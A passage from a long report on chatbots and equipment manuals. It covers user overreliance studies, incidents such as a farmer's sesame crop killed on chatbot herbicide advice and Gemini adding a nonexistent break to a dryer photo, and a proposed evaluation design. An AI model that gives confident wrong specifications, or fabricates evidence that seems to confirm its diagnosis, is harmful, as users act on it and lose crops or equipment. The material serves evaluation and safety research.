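The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes an experiment that is closer to looking up a specification. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) paid 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a figure described as correct "according to the AI", and the participant had to say whether the figure was right. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves. Each participant checked ten figures, and the last seven, four of which were wrong, counted towards the results.

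The share of errors that participants caught depended on the type of error:

| Error in the figure | Errors caught | Similar error in a manual |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled number, such as two confused digits | 82% | 35 N·m instead of 25 |
| Figure from the wrong year or category | About 77% | The torque for a bolt in another row |
| Figure that breaks the rules for reading the table | 31% | A value that applies only under other conditions |

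Each rate comes from only a few tables, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Even so, participants missed almost one in five of the simplest errors when the source was on the same screen and checking was their only job.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that participants were less likely to correct errors when doing so took extra effort. Half of the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one, and they did let more errors through. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent compared with 66 for the other half. The difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics. For a mechanic, though, accepting a wrong torque is more serious than doubting a correct one, because it can damage the pump, while checking the manual takes only a minute.

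People who viewed AI favorably missed more errors than skeptics did. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, perhaps because it was only £0.75. It also didn't matter whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong, so a few early mistakes may not be enough to make users more careful.

### Approving a flawed plan

Procedures are harder to check than single values because each step can look sensible even when the whole procedure is wrong. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people an assistant based on GPT-3.5 that planned six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight, and then carried out each plan in a simulation. Three of the plans were flawed. About half of the participants could edit the plans, and all of them reported whether they trusted the plans.

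Among participants who could not edit the plans, 79 to 97 percent trusted each flawed plan and 81 to 97 percent trusted each sound one, so their trust depended very little on whether the plan was sound.

Some flaws were hard to see. In a currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, and the assistant carried out only one of them. The plan looked sensible, and participants could recognize the flaw only if they remembered the tutorial's rule that each step should contain one action. The task always failed when participants could not edit the plan, and succeeded 10 to 13 percent of the time when they could.

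Editing plans that were already sound lowered their average quality from a perfect 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Supervising the assistant as it worked was more useful in a travel task, where the plan was right but the assistant often chose the wrong itinerary. Among people who had not edited the plan, success rose from 6 to 23 percent when they could approve or change each action, though most still failed to correct the error.

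### Citations and trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, although skeptical people may be more likely to check. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reports a similar finding by Kim and colleagues, that sources made people more confident in their own responses.

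Few users look at the sources that language models cite. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports a user study in which ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but users hovered over them only about 22 percent of the time and clicked on them about 12 percent. Users were highly satisfied even with systems whose references were less accurate.

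Users miss errors more because they rarely check the manual than because they check it carelessly. If a mechanic checks 12 percent of a chatbot's answers against the manual and catches 82 percent of the wrong digits in those answers, the mechanic would catch only about one in ten of all the wrong digits.

These studies tested citations but did not test quotation marks, page numbers or a confident tone. A page number in a manual could well have the same effect, since it also suggests that someone could check the claim. The evidence on style is indirect. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) had people evaluate answers from several models in three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and let wrong but well-written answers pass. The researchers changed the tasks and scoring forms between rounds, so the study can't isolate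 the effect of tone.

### The experiments closest to manual use

No published experiment appears to have planted errors in an assistant's version of an equipment manual and counted how many users acted on them. *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (2026) warns that convincing but wrong answers could lead to harmful actions during repairs, but it evaluates only the answers, not how people use them.

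The closest experiment is *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024), in which 16 people used two assistants for help with software tasks. Participants often followed wrong instructions word for word, did not notice the errors and completed few of the tasks. One assistant had information about the specific software and gave better answers, but participants did not use it differently or rate it significantly higher. Users who cannot tell which assistant is better have little basis for deciding when to check the manual.

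In *RegulAR*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026) observed six people doing physical tasks while wearing headsets that displayed the steps and let them question GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images. Three set up equipment for a meeting and three made a cake in a mug. They asked questions such as "Is this right?" and "Can I move on?", because a mistake in one step could spoil a later one. They rarely needed to be told the next step. The researchers built likely points of failure into the tasks but did not plant errors in GPT-4V's answers.

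They then built an assistant that tracks which steps depend on which. In a test with 12 people, participants reported that it helped them understand the task and recover from mistakes better than a model without this information did.

### When assistance helps

An assistant that makes some errors can still be worth using. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI suggestions reduced the time and cost of labeling data, and note that people who review the suggestions can be more accurate than the AI alone. Jo's search system also seems to have saved aircraft technicians time. It sent them to the official manual, so they had no generated instructions to check.

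Whether an assistant that writes the instructions makes work safer depends on what would happen without it. If an assistant gets a share e of torque values wrong and users catch a share c of those errors, the share of wrong values that reach a bolt is

e × (1 − c).

With 2 percent of values wrong and half of the errors caught, 1 percent of bolts get the wrong torque. This would be an improvement if mechanics working from the manual misread, misremember or skip the value more than 1 percent of the time. The experiments described here did not measure that rate, so they can't show whether it would be an improvement.

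### Training users and making them think

Teaching users where a model tends to fail can help them catch more of its errors. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people whether they would use GPT-3.5 to answer each of several multiple-choice questions, then taught them the model's strengths and weaknesses and asked again. Eighteen of the 20 became better at predicting when the model would fail. The study had no comparison group, and the participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends, so other users may benefit more or less.

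Some participants applied the lessons too broadly. Their accuracy at predicting failures rose from 60 to 92 percent for elementary mathematics but fell from 64 to 12 percent for questions about moral scenarios.

An earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues used the same descriptions of the model's failures and found no improvement in the accuracy of people's final answers. Stringham and colleagues point out that someone who rightly distrusts the model may not know the answer either. A mechanic with a manual can look it up. A short lesson, such as never using a torque value or part number that the model gives from memory, might therefore work better in a workshop than in a quiz.

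Designers can also make users stop and think before they accept an answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people, who reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained an error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to imagine what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third did both, and a fourth did neither.

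The paper's abstract overstates the evidence when it says that identifying assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. People who did this exercise accepted the fewest flawed plans, but the difference was statistically significant only in comparison with the group that imagined a step failing, not with the group that did no exercise. In a statistical model that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the odds of judging a plan correctly were less than half as high with the assumptions exercise as with no exercise.

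Users also misjudged which exercise worked. They found imagining a failure more helpful, although the group that did so accepted flawed plans most often. Ghosh and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which similar exercises did reduce overreliance, but people often found the most effective ones frustrating. A workshop would have to test any such exercise on its own staff, because the exercise could slow them down without preventing errors.

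The missing step in one plan resembles a warning omitted from a manual. Ghosh and colleagues did not compare how well people detected different types of error, because each type appeared in a different task.

### What makes an error in a manual easy to catch

The effort of opening the source probably matters most. Participants in the greenhouse gas experiment had the right table in front of them, but a mechanic may have to wash their hands, find a computer and search hundreds of pages. An assistant that displays the original passage next to its answer removes most of that work. But seeing the passage doesn't help much with forced mapping, where the step is real and the user has to notice that its conditions don't apply.

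*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared 13 studies of automation bias. The four that found none all had experts doing tasks that suited their work. Three others with experts doing realistic tasks found only weak evidence of it. Many of the studies with clear automation bias used online workers, who had little stake in the result and earned more by working fast. The experts may therefore have done better partly because they cared about the task, and expertise itself may help less than these results suggest.

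Experts are best at catching errors that a good model is less likely to make. An experienced mechanic would immediately reject 250 N·m for a small bolt. But a model that has learned the usual range of torques is more likely to write 20 or 35 N·m where the manual specifies 25, and a mechanic cannot tell from general experience which value is right for a particular pump.

Sometimes the machine reveals the error. Here is how some mistakes with the made-up pump might come to light:

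| Error in the answer | First sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Bolts too thick for the holes | The bolts do not go in |
| 35 N·m instead of 25 | Possibly a damaged bolt, but often nothing |
| Last 90-degree turn left out | Perhaps a leak after weeks of use |
| Battery warning left out | Nothing, unless a tool causes a short circuit |
| Wire from the battery straight to the switch | The motor runs normally until a fault occurs with no fuse to stop it |

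Only the first error reliably stops the work. After the others, the pump may start normally, which the mechanic could take as proof that the instructions were right. Bolts that are too thin may give no warning either, as in the BAC One-Eleven accident. Delayed failure can also increase trust, because each job that seems to go well can make the mechanic less likely to check the next answer. Laboratory sessions of an hour or two can't measure this effect, because they end long before anything would leak or break.

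## Case reports of people who relied on model output in place of a manual

News stories and first-hand accounts sometimes record harm that laboratory experiments cannot, though few involve an equipment manual. In most, the user could have found the answer on a product label, in a table of specifications or by examining the product itself.

### A herbicide that killed the crop

In July 2026 a farmer in Chuzhou, Anhui province, China, lost about 10 hectares (25 acres) of sesame after following a chatbot's spraying plan. The account closest to the events is 凤凰网's *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), a story by the outlet Litchi News, whose reporter read the chat log.

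The farmer, a 67-year-old surnamed Wu, had used the app for about a year to decide when to sow, spray and fertilize. He doubted its answers at first, but they proved useful and he stopped checking them. According to asiae.co.kr's *Sesame Died Before the Weeds*, he asked on July 10 about weeds in his rice, then asked how to kill both weeds and insects in his sesame, adding that he wanted to spray by drone. The app produced a full plan with two herbicides, haloxyfop-P and fomesafen, and two insecticides. Wu mixed the chemicals and sprayed the whole field. By the next day, the sesame was dying faster than the weeds. The Star's *AI pest control advice destroys farmer’s entire sesame crop* (2026) reports an estimated loss of 150,000 yuan.

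The herbicide's label is the authoritative document, but the reporter relied on local experts. A pesticide dealer said that fomesafen is for broadleaf weeds in soybean fields and must not be sprayed on sesame. An agricultural technician said that farmers can use it on some other crops, but only by aiming it at the weeds. TechRadar's *Farmer ends up killing 25 acres of his crops after trusting AI* points out that sesame is also a broadleaf plant.

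The reports do not establish what kind of error this was. The app may have misapplied a soybean plan to sesame, made up the combination, or accurately repeated a web page that was wrong. Confusion with Wu's earlier question about rice would not explain a soybean herbicide. The company's customer service told the reporter that the app has no knowledge base of its own and combines public information from the web. They promised to look for the page responsible but had not reported back when the story was published.

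A model can give a wrong answer by accurately repeating a bad page, as well as by inventing something. Willison's *36 posts tagged “hallucinations”* describes a Google AI summary that announced a release date for *Encanto 2*, a film that does not exist. The model had correctly summarized a fan website for made-up sequels. If Wu's plan came from a similar source, a model that copied more accurately would have given him the same herbicide.

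When Wu asked the app what had gone wrong, it named fomesafen as the cause. The app could evidently produce the relevant information, so Wu might have caught the error before he sprayed if he had asked whether each chemical was safe for sesame. The later question was easier, though, because Wu already knew that the crop had died.

A line of small print above the chat warned that the output might be wrong and needed checking. Wu told the reporter he had never noticed it, and that a caution in the plan itself would have stopped him. A year of good advice had probably also made him more likely to trust the output without checking it.

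### Specifications from the wrong engine

Roberts (2025), in *Artifical Intelligence and Its Use In Specification Retrieval*, tested whether an AI tool could supply the exact dimensions, clearances and torques that people need to rebuild engines. Roberts writes for AERA, a trade association that provides engine specifications to its members. He picked 20 gasoline and diesel engines, old and new, and asked the tool for several measurements of each. On average, 21 percent of the answers were correct, ranging from 6 percent for valve stem height to 40 percent for the diameter of the connecting rod's big end.

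Many of the wrong answers gave the same value and didn't link to a source. Roberts concludes that the tool had taken a published specification from another engine, which would be misapplication. But a model that never learned the right value could also give a common one instead, and the answers would look the same.

This was a test, so nobody built an engine to the wrong figures. The results are hard to interpret because Roberts doesn't name the tool or give his prompts, and newer models may do much better. With 20 engines, every score should be a multiple of 5 percent, so the 6 percent probably comes from a smaller number of engines. AERA occasionally finds a misplaced decimal point, reversed digits or a faulty conversion in its own data, and it uses measurements reported by members where a manufacturer publishes no specification. It also has an interest in the outcome, since the article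 ends by recommending AERA as the source for specifications.

### Invented features, quotations and faults

Soundslice is a web service that turns photographs of sheet music into music that users can play back and edit. Holovaty (2025), who works on the service, recounts in *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* that its error logs began to fill with screenshots of ChatGPT conversations. They showed guitar tablature typed in plain characters, which Soundslice had never supported. Holovaty was puzzled for weeks until he tried ChatGPT himself and got instructions to create a Soundslice account and import the tablature to hear it.

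In this case the developer, Holovaty, knew that the feature did not exist, and he reproduced the error. ChatGPT had made up a fact about a product, which is close to hallucinated recall, although it is unclear from the account whether ChatGPT searched the web first. New users arrived with false expectations, and Holovaty felt that this made the company look bad. Soundslice then built the importer, which had been near the bottom of his list for the year.

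ChatGPT's claim is now true, so anyone repeating the test would mark the answer correct. Willison quotes another programmer, Steve Yegge, who deliberately added the commands that AI agents guessed at to a tool called Beads, until nearly every guess worked. A pump manufacturer cannot use this approach to make an incorrect torque value safe.

In 2026, *The New York Times* printed a hallucinated quotation attributed to the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre. An AI tool had summarized his views and presented the summary as his own words. According to the editors' note, which Willison reproduces, Poilievre did not call politicians who switch parties turncoats in the speech he gave that April. The newspaper replaced the quotation, and its note said the reporter should have checked it.

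Collins (2026), in *‘I don't understand how this happens’*, describes the owner of a broken clothes dryer who gave Google's Gemini a photograph of the heating element. Gemini diagnosed a break in the coil. The owner could not see one and asked for an arrow pointing to it. Gemini returned the photograph with an arrow added, along with a break in the coil that was not in the original.

Lenta.ru's *Раскрыта опасность нейросетей для ремонта бытовой техники* (2026), a Russian summary of the story, adds that people discussing it online suspected an image-editing tool, which redraws the picture instead of placing a mark on top of it. If they are right, there were two errors, an unsupported diagnosis and then an edited photograph that seemed to confirm it. Neither is hallucinated recall, because Gemini did not claim that a manual described the fault.

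Lenta.ru mentions no measurement of the coil, so the coil may have had a real break that the photograph did not show. It also reports no purchase or injury, only the risk that an owner would buy an unnecessary part or damage a good one. The online commenters recommended testing the element with a meter.

### Two successful diagnoses

Chatbots have also helped people diagnose faults. *Claude diagnosed my washing machine problem in minutes* (Sood, 2026) describes an error code that seemed to mean the machine needed replacing. Claude asked questions that led to the real problem, and Sood did not have to replace it. *Car owner uses Claude AI to correctly diagnose car problem* (Morales, 2026) reports that a car owner gave Claude a two-minute recording of a strange noise. Claude analyzed a spectrogram, a picture of the sound's frequencies over time, and identified an odd throbbing. A qualified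 mechanic confirmed its diagnosis.

A diagnosis that is only a good guess can still be useful because the owner can test it. If the suggested cause is wrong, the fault usually remains, and a mechanic can check before anyone buys a part. A wrong torque value often gives no sign that it is wrong. The advice Wu followed was also a guess he could have tested, by spraying one corner of the field and waiting a day, but he applied it to the whole field at once.

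### Why case reports cannot give a rate

A well-documented case proves that a particular harm can happen, and sometimes shows how. It cannot show how often. The number of published cases is roughly

reports = N × h × r,

where N is the number of people who asked, h the share who came to harm and r the share of harmed people whose story was published. Suppose there are ten reports and one harmed person in ten gets into the news. The ten reports could come from 10,000 users with a 1 percent risk of harm, or from 10 million users with a risk of one in 100,000. In practice nobody knows N or r for questions about manuals.

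The publication rate r also varies greatly between errors. Wu's crop died overnight, the loss was large, and the chat log connected it to the app. If a mechanic overtightens a bolt on a chatbot's advice and it breaks two years later, probably nobody will suspect the chatbot. Soundslice discovered its problem only because failed uploads appeared in its logs. Successes are also reported selectively, since a surprising diagnosis makes a better story than a correct torque value. Wu's year of useful answers reached the news only because the last answer was disastrous.

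Willison describes a database of court cases that lists an incident only if a legal decision confirms that someone submitted AI-invented material. It grew from 116 cases in late May 2025 to 168 in early July, but the increase may reflect more lawyers using AI or more judges checking for invented material.

Several reports of an incident may share one source. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1654* lists three articles about Wu's sesame, but two draw on Litchi News and the third on the Taiwanese outlet CTWANT, so they are not three independent investigations. The database's entry for Soundslice, *Report 6236*, contains only Holovaty's own article, but that article is stronger evidence because he examined the logs and reproduced the error.

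Retelling a case can also introduce errors into the kinds of details that matter in a manual. OECD's *AI-Generated Pesticide Advice Destroys 150 Acres of Sesame in Anhui* (2026), a summary labeled as AI-generated, replaced the Chinese unit mu with acres, making the field seem six times too large. TechRadar printed the name of a herbicide that does not exist, and TechSpot identified that name as a different, real herbicide.

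| Detail | Original report | Retelling | Outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 150 mu, about 25 acres | 150 acres | OECD |
| Herbicide that killed the sesame | Fomesafen | "Flusulfasulfaether" | TechRadar |
| Herbicide that killed the sesame | Fomesafen | Flufenacet | TechSpot |

A farmer who read the TechSpot story as a warning would avoid the wrong chemical.

百姓关注's *农户照搬AI方案致百亩芝麻一夜枯萎* (2026), another Chinese report, identifies the app as Doubao, a ByteDance chatbot, but the AI Incident Database describes the product as not publicly confirmed. The Litchi News story gives the plan's title and the four chemicals but not the whole conversation, so readers cannot check the doses, the exact wording of Wu's questions, or whether the app searched the web and listed its sources. Without those details, nobody outside the company can tell whether the error came from invention, misapplication, or accurate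 copying of a bad page.

### Work that requires the current manual

In some kinds of work, such as US aircraft maintenance, a value must come from a particular document. The eCFR's *§ 43.13 Performance rules (general)* requires anyone who maintains an aircraft to use the methods in the manufacturer's current maintenance manual or Instructions for Continued Airworthiness, or other methods acceptable to the Federal Aviation Administration's Administrator. AviationPros' *Part 43* emphasizes that the word "shall" in the rule makes this an obligation.

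The Instructions for Continued Airworthiness contain the information a mechanic needs to keep an aircraft safe, including how often to inspect and lubricate each part, how much wear is tolerable and when to overhaul it, according to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. A mechanic cannot derive a wear limit from general knowledge, because it depends on the part's design and on what the manufacturer has learned from testing and service.

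Even a model that reproduced the manual perfectly from its training could give a mechanic a limit that is no longer current, because a manufacturer can change a limit after a part fails in service.

Under Section 43.13, an airline that must run a continuous maintenance and inspection program can generally use the methods in its own maintenance manual. Those methods may differ from the manufacturer's, and a reader can't tell from an unsourced answer which ones it follows.

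A mechanic must follow the manual and also leave the aircraft in a condition at least equal to its original or properly altered one. Section 43.13 contains no exception for a mechanic who followed wrong advice in good faith. The eCFR's *§ 91.403 General* makes the owner or operator primarily responsible for keeping the aircraft airworthy.

Section 43.13 doesn't prohibit a mechanic from asking a chatbot where to look. If the chatbot answers "25 N·m" and the manual specifies the same torque, a mechanic who uses that value has arguably used the prescribed method. But the mechanic can't know that without opening the manual, and an unsourced answer doesn't help them find the page. An answer that cites the document, revision and page at least shortens the search, even if its torque value is wrong.

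## An evaluation that would test faithful reproduction

No published test shows whether a given model reproduces a manual faithfully, because each one leaves out something a mechanic needs. Ha and colleagues scored answers only by similarity in meaning; Kumar and colleagues, who built *Enginuity*, scored only part descriptions; and Lee and colleagues altered words but not numbers. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Visual Generation in the New Era* that no established benchmark systematically checks whether generated circuit diagrams or flowcharts are correct. The proposed design below combines the useful parts of these and other tests, but nobody appears to have run it as a whole.

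### Which manuals, and what the model receives

The test would draw on three groups of manuals:

- widely copied ones, such as the owner's manual of a popular car
- obscure ones, such as the manual for an industrial pump
- ones published after the model's training ended

The third group should contain manuals for new products, or only the fields that changed in a revision, because a new revision often repeats most of the old one.

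How widely a manual circulates is only a rough guide to what a model knows. Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, asked models about news events with and without a passage to read. With no passage, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 1,422 of 1,825 questions about events before its training ended, and DeepSeek-V3 answered 749. A tester should therefore put every question to every model without a source first, then repeat it under three other conditions:

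| What the model receives | What it has to do |
|---|---|
| The question alone | Recall the answer or decline |
| The question and the page as text | Copy |
| The question and an image of the page | Transcribe |
| The question and a search program for the whole collection | Work from whatever pages the search finds |

If a model does well with text and badly with images, the problem is in reading the image. In the last condition, the tester should record whether the search found the right page, since the model cannot copy a value it never received. The collection should also include several revisions of the same manual, to test whether the model quotes the wrong one.

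Prompt wording can change the results a great deal. One of Lai and Huang's prompts told models to check whether the passage was reliable, then answer from it or abstain. With this prompt, OpenAI's o4-mini adopted 87 percent of the planted answers in false passages about older events, up from 34 percent. A tester should choose several prompts in advance, including the short kind a mechanic would type, and report the results for each.

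### Pairs of pages that differ in one detail

When a model gives the right torque with the manual attached, it may have read the value from the page, recalled it or guessed it. To find out which, the tester needs a second version of the page with only one critical field changed. For the made-up pump manual, the altered page would say 31 N·m instead of 25, and the tester would ask for the torque in a new chat with only that page attached.

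| Answer to the altered page | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 31 N·m | The model read the page |
| 25 N·m | The model recited the original value or guessed a common one |
| Any other torque | The model misread the page or invented a value |

If a model returns the original value for a manual published after its training, it must have guessed.

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes one precedent for this control, a method called NumEdit that changes exactly one number in a math problem the model can already solve. A model that relies on memory may still give the old answer.

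The pairs also show how much memory inflates an ordinary test score. Suppose a model reads the value from the page with probability r. When it doesn't, it falls back on memory, which supplies the original value with probability m. Then

accuracy on original pages = r + (1 − r) × m

accuracy on altered pages = r

If r is 0.90 and m is 0.70, the model scores 97 percent on the original pages and 90 percent on the altered ones. The model has ten reading failures per hundred questions, and a test that used only the original pages would miss seven of them. Those failures would reappear with a manual the model had never seen. The calculation assumes that the altered pages are no harder to read. The tester can check that assumption with the manuals published after training, where the model should score about the same on both versions.

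The alterations have to be plausible, because an absurd torque would test whether the model notices absurdities. The new torque also shouldn't come from another edition, since the model could produce that value from memory. Both digits should change, so that a smudge is unlikely to turn one value into the other. If the torque also appears in a table or figure, it has to change there too, or the page will be inconsistent. In other pairs, the altered page would have two steps swapped, a different part number or unit, or a warning attached to a different step.

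The tester can generate diagrams from a list of connections, as Guo and colleagues did. In the pump's list, the tester would change "switch to lamp" to "fuse to lamp", then draw both versions. A model that still lists the usual connection from the switch has missed one wire and invented another. Its edge F1, which combines missed and invented connections, is still 10 / (10 + 1 + 1), or 0.83, so the altered wire, the only one that matters for this control, needs its own score.

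A model might also flag 31 N·m as an unusual torque, which would be useful because real manuals contain misprints. The scoring should accept an answer like "The page gives 31 N·m, but I would expect 25", and fail one that gives 25 as the page's value. Models often don't mention such conflicts. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five leading models documents that contradicted facts the models had learned. In multiple-choice tests, only about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict. Gemini and two open models mentioned it more often in their reasoning, which many chat services hide, than in their answers.

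The evaluation needs altered pages, and asking the model whether it used the page cannot replace them. In *Context or Knowledge* (2026), Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues had four open models answer a question from a short document, replaced or removed the document in each model's stored working state, and then asked where the answer had come from. In the main experiment, this change never affected the reply, which depended on traces left from producing the answer. The study did not establish that such replies are accurate in general.

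### Why a similarity score is not enough

A similarity score treats a wrong torque as a tiny flaw. The pump page has 582 characters, counting spaces and line breaks. Lee and colleagues use a common formula for similarity:

similarity = 1 − (edit distance) / (length of the longer text)

If a model copies a 582-character passage but writes 52 N·m instead of 25 N·m, two characters differ, so the similarity is 1 − 2/582, or 99.7 percent. A mechanic who followed the copy would apply more than twice the correct torque.

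An alternative is to count the critical fields. The text of the page has ten: the pump model, the revision, the battery warning, the new gasket, the number of bolts, their part number, the hand-tightening, the torque, the bolt order and the final 90-degree turn. The table compares four outputs.

| Output | Similarity | Critical fields right | Usable page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy | 100% | 10 of 10 | Yes |
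| 52 N·m instead of 25 | 99.7% | 9 of 10 | No |
| Battery warning left out | 89.5% | 9 of 10 | No |
| Sentence describing the cover left out | 86.6% | 10 of 10 | Yes |

The copy with the harmless omission gets the lowest similarity score, and the copy with the doubled torque gets the second-highest, after the perfect copy. The copy with the wrong torque would score even higher on a longer page. The nv-recall measure used for memorized books has the same weakness.

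Scores that compare meaning don't solve the problem. BERTScore, the measure Ha and colleagues used, converts each token into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context, then matches the tokens of the two texts. In *FinNuE*, Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that it gave a score of 0.97 to two sentences that differed only in whether revenue had risen by 2 or 20 percent. It also rated "4%" as closer to "40%" than to "3.56%". When they compared pairs of sentences from different contexts, with numbers altered by fixed rules, BERTScore picked the pair with the smaller numerical change about 48 percent of the time, no better than chance.

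The Cessna study contains an example of the opposite error, in which the score fails to show that an answer is right. GPT-4.1 correctly answered that a certain tube fitting needs 450 to 500 inch-pounds of torque and named the right table. The answer's BERTScore was 0.866, slightly below the average of 0.872 for all 100 answers, presumably because the reference answer contained only the torque.

### Scoring the fields, steps and connections

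A program can check most critical fields by exact match after converting units and removing differences in spacing. It should accept "18 pound-feet" for 25 N·m, within a tolerance that an engineer sets. *olmOCR 2* (2025) uses similar pass-or-fail checks for transcribed pages, such as whether a certain phrase appears, because edit distance does not measure whether a transcription is correct in practice.

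The program also has to check that each value belongs to the right part. *A Strong Harness Narrows the Model Gap* (2026), which tests the conversion of legislative bills into structured files, acknowledges that one of its measures counts a correctly worded passage as a match even when it is in the wrong place. For a torque table, the program should therefore compare whole rows.

The test should score the order of steps separately. A program can check whether every pair of steps is in the right order, but an engineer should mark the pairs where order matters, since a mechanic can sometimes do two steps in either order. A warning counts as present only if it comes before the step it covers. For diagrams, the test would report node F1 and edge F1, counting each terminal as a node and each wire as a separate edge, even when several wires connect the same two terminals. If the model returns a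 picture, two people should trace its connections independently.

To test refusal, the tester would make a third version of each page with the torque value removed. The correct response is to say that the page doesn't give one. The test must also count refusals when the answer is on the page, because a model could otherwise score well by refusing every question. For example, when Lai and Huang told GPT-5.1 to check the passage first, its accuracy on older events with true passages fell from 92 to 63 percent, almost entirely because it abstained more. Some questions should also describe a situation the procedure doesn't cover, to test for forced mapping.

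Errors differ in how much harm they do, so the test needs weights. Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ParseBench-2*, set theirs before designing the score. They call an error critical if it can mislead the reader, and major if it leaves a visible gap. On a scale of 100, one critical error must cost at least 10 points however long the page is, and a major error at least 5. A harmless change in format must cost nothing. They then made known changes to correct outputs and revised the scoring program until it followed these rules more closely. The final score for most kinds of content is

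score = min(content score, 100 − penalties for errors).

Because of the second term, a serious error lowers the score even on a long, mostly correct page. When a program invented a table of percentages on one page, an older measure gave its output 98.6, the same as a correct output, while the new one gave it 58.7. Doulcet and colleagues work for LlamaIndex, whose own product came first in their ranking, and they measured the score's accuracy on the same kinds of changes they had used to develop it. Their method is still a good model for manuals, where experienced mechanics could set the penalties.

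A 10-point penalty would be too lenient for the pump, because the page with 52 N·m would still get min(99.7, 90) = 90, which looks like a good mark. The main result should therefore be the share of pages with no critical error, with the weighted score beside it to help developers find the worst problems.

### How many fields the test needs

A model that makes no errors in a test may still make them in use. If its true error rate is p and errors are independent, the chance of seeing none in n fields is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

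upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 fields, the bound is 0.99 percent, so a perfect score is still compatible with an error rate of nearly one in 100. Statisticians call the approximation for this bound the rule of three. Medical researchers use it to bound the risk of complications that have not yet occurred, according to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026).

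| Claim to support, with 95% confidence | Fields needed if the model makes no errors |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 error in 100 | 299 |
| Fewer than 1 error in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Fewer than 1 error in 10,000 | 29,956 |

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives the middle figure for critical fields in financial documents. One error raises the last requirement to about 47,400 fields.

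A model's error rate also has to be well below the claimed rate for it to have a good chance of passing. If its true error rate is exactly one in 10,000, it will get through 29,956 fields without an error only 5 percent of the time. A model with one-tenth of that error rate will pass about 74 percent of the time.

All of these figures assume that errors are independent, but errors in manuals are not. A model that misreads one column heading may get every torque in the table wrong. *KinyaMed* (2026) raises the same concern about its own test items, many of which derive from the same few phrases, and concludes that the effective sample is closer to the number of phrases than to the number of items. A standard correction is

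effective sample = n / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ),

where k is the number of fields from each manual and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same manual. With 300 fields from ten manuals and a correlation of just 0.1, the effective sample is about 77, and the upper bound rises from 1 to 3.8 percent. Adding more manuals therefore helps more than adding fields from the same ones. Asking the same question ten times shows whether the answer varies, but does not add nine new fields.

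The answer key has to be more accurate than the model. Kumar and colleagues used a language model to extract their key from the parts tables, and people who checked 830 items found that 98.7 percent were right. That is accurate enough to compare models that often fail. But at that error rate, a key with 29,956 fields would contain about 390 errors, while a model that meets the claim would make at most about three. The key should come from the publisher's own files, and a person should check every disagreement between the model and the key against the page.

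Most testers therefore cannot support a general claim of one error in 10,000, because it would require testing tens of thousands of fields from a very large number of manuals. A narrower claim is more practical. An airline that uses a single manual could test every critical field in it, which removes the uncertainty from sampling fields. It would still have to repeat the questions, because the model's answers can vary between chats.

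### Testing the people as well

A second part of the test would measure whether users catch the remaining errors. Mechanics would do real jobs on training equipment that cannot hurt anyone. One group would work from the manual alone, another would get the model's answer with the manual available elsewhere in the workshop, and a third would see the answer next to the original passage.

Most of the answers the mechanics receive should be right, as they would be in practice. The wrong ones should be errors the model made in the first part of the test, because errors that researchers invent may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. The main result would be the share of wrong values that mechanics acted on. The researchers should also record which mechanics opened the manual, how long the job took and how often mechanics rejected a correct answer.

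If each person sees one wrong answer, about 96 people are enough to estimate the share of errors people catch to within 10 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. Smaller groups could still be enough to detect large differences, such as 20 versus 80 percent.

The test also needs a baseline for human error. Mechanics would copy the same fields by hand from the same pages, and the same program would score their copies. They should get the altered pages too, since an experienced mechanic may write down the usual torque value out of habit instead of the printed one, and a model may make the same error.

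The human baseline can use a smaller sample than the main test if people make more errors than the model. If people get one field in 200 wrong, a sample of 3,000 fields would contain about 15 errors, enough to estimate their true error rate at roughly 0.3 to 0.8 percent if errors are independent. At 20 seconds a field, the copying would take about 17 hours. If the model's error rate were 0.1 percent, it would be clearly better than people at copying, though not necessarily at noticing that a value looks wrong.

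### Objections

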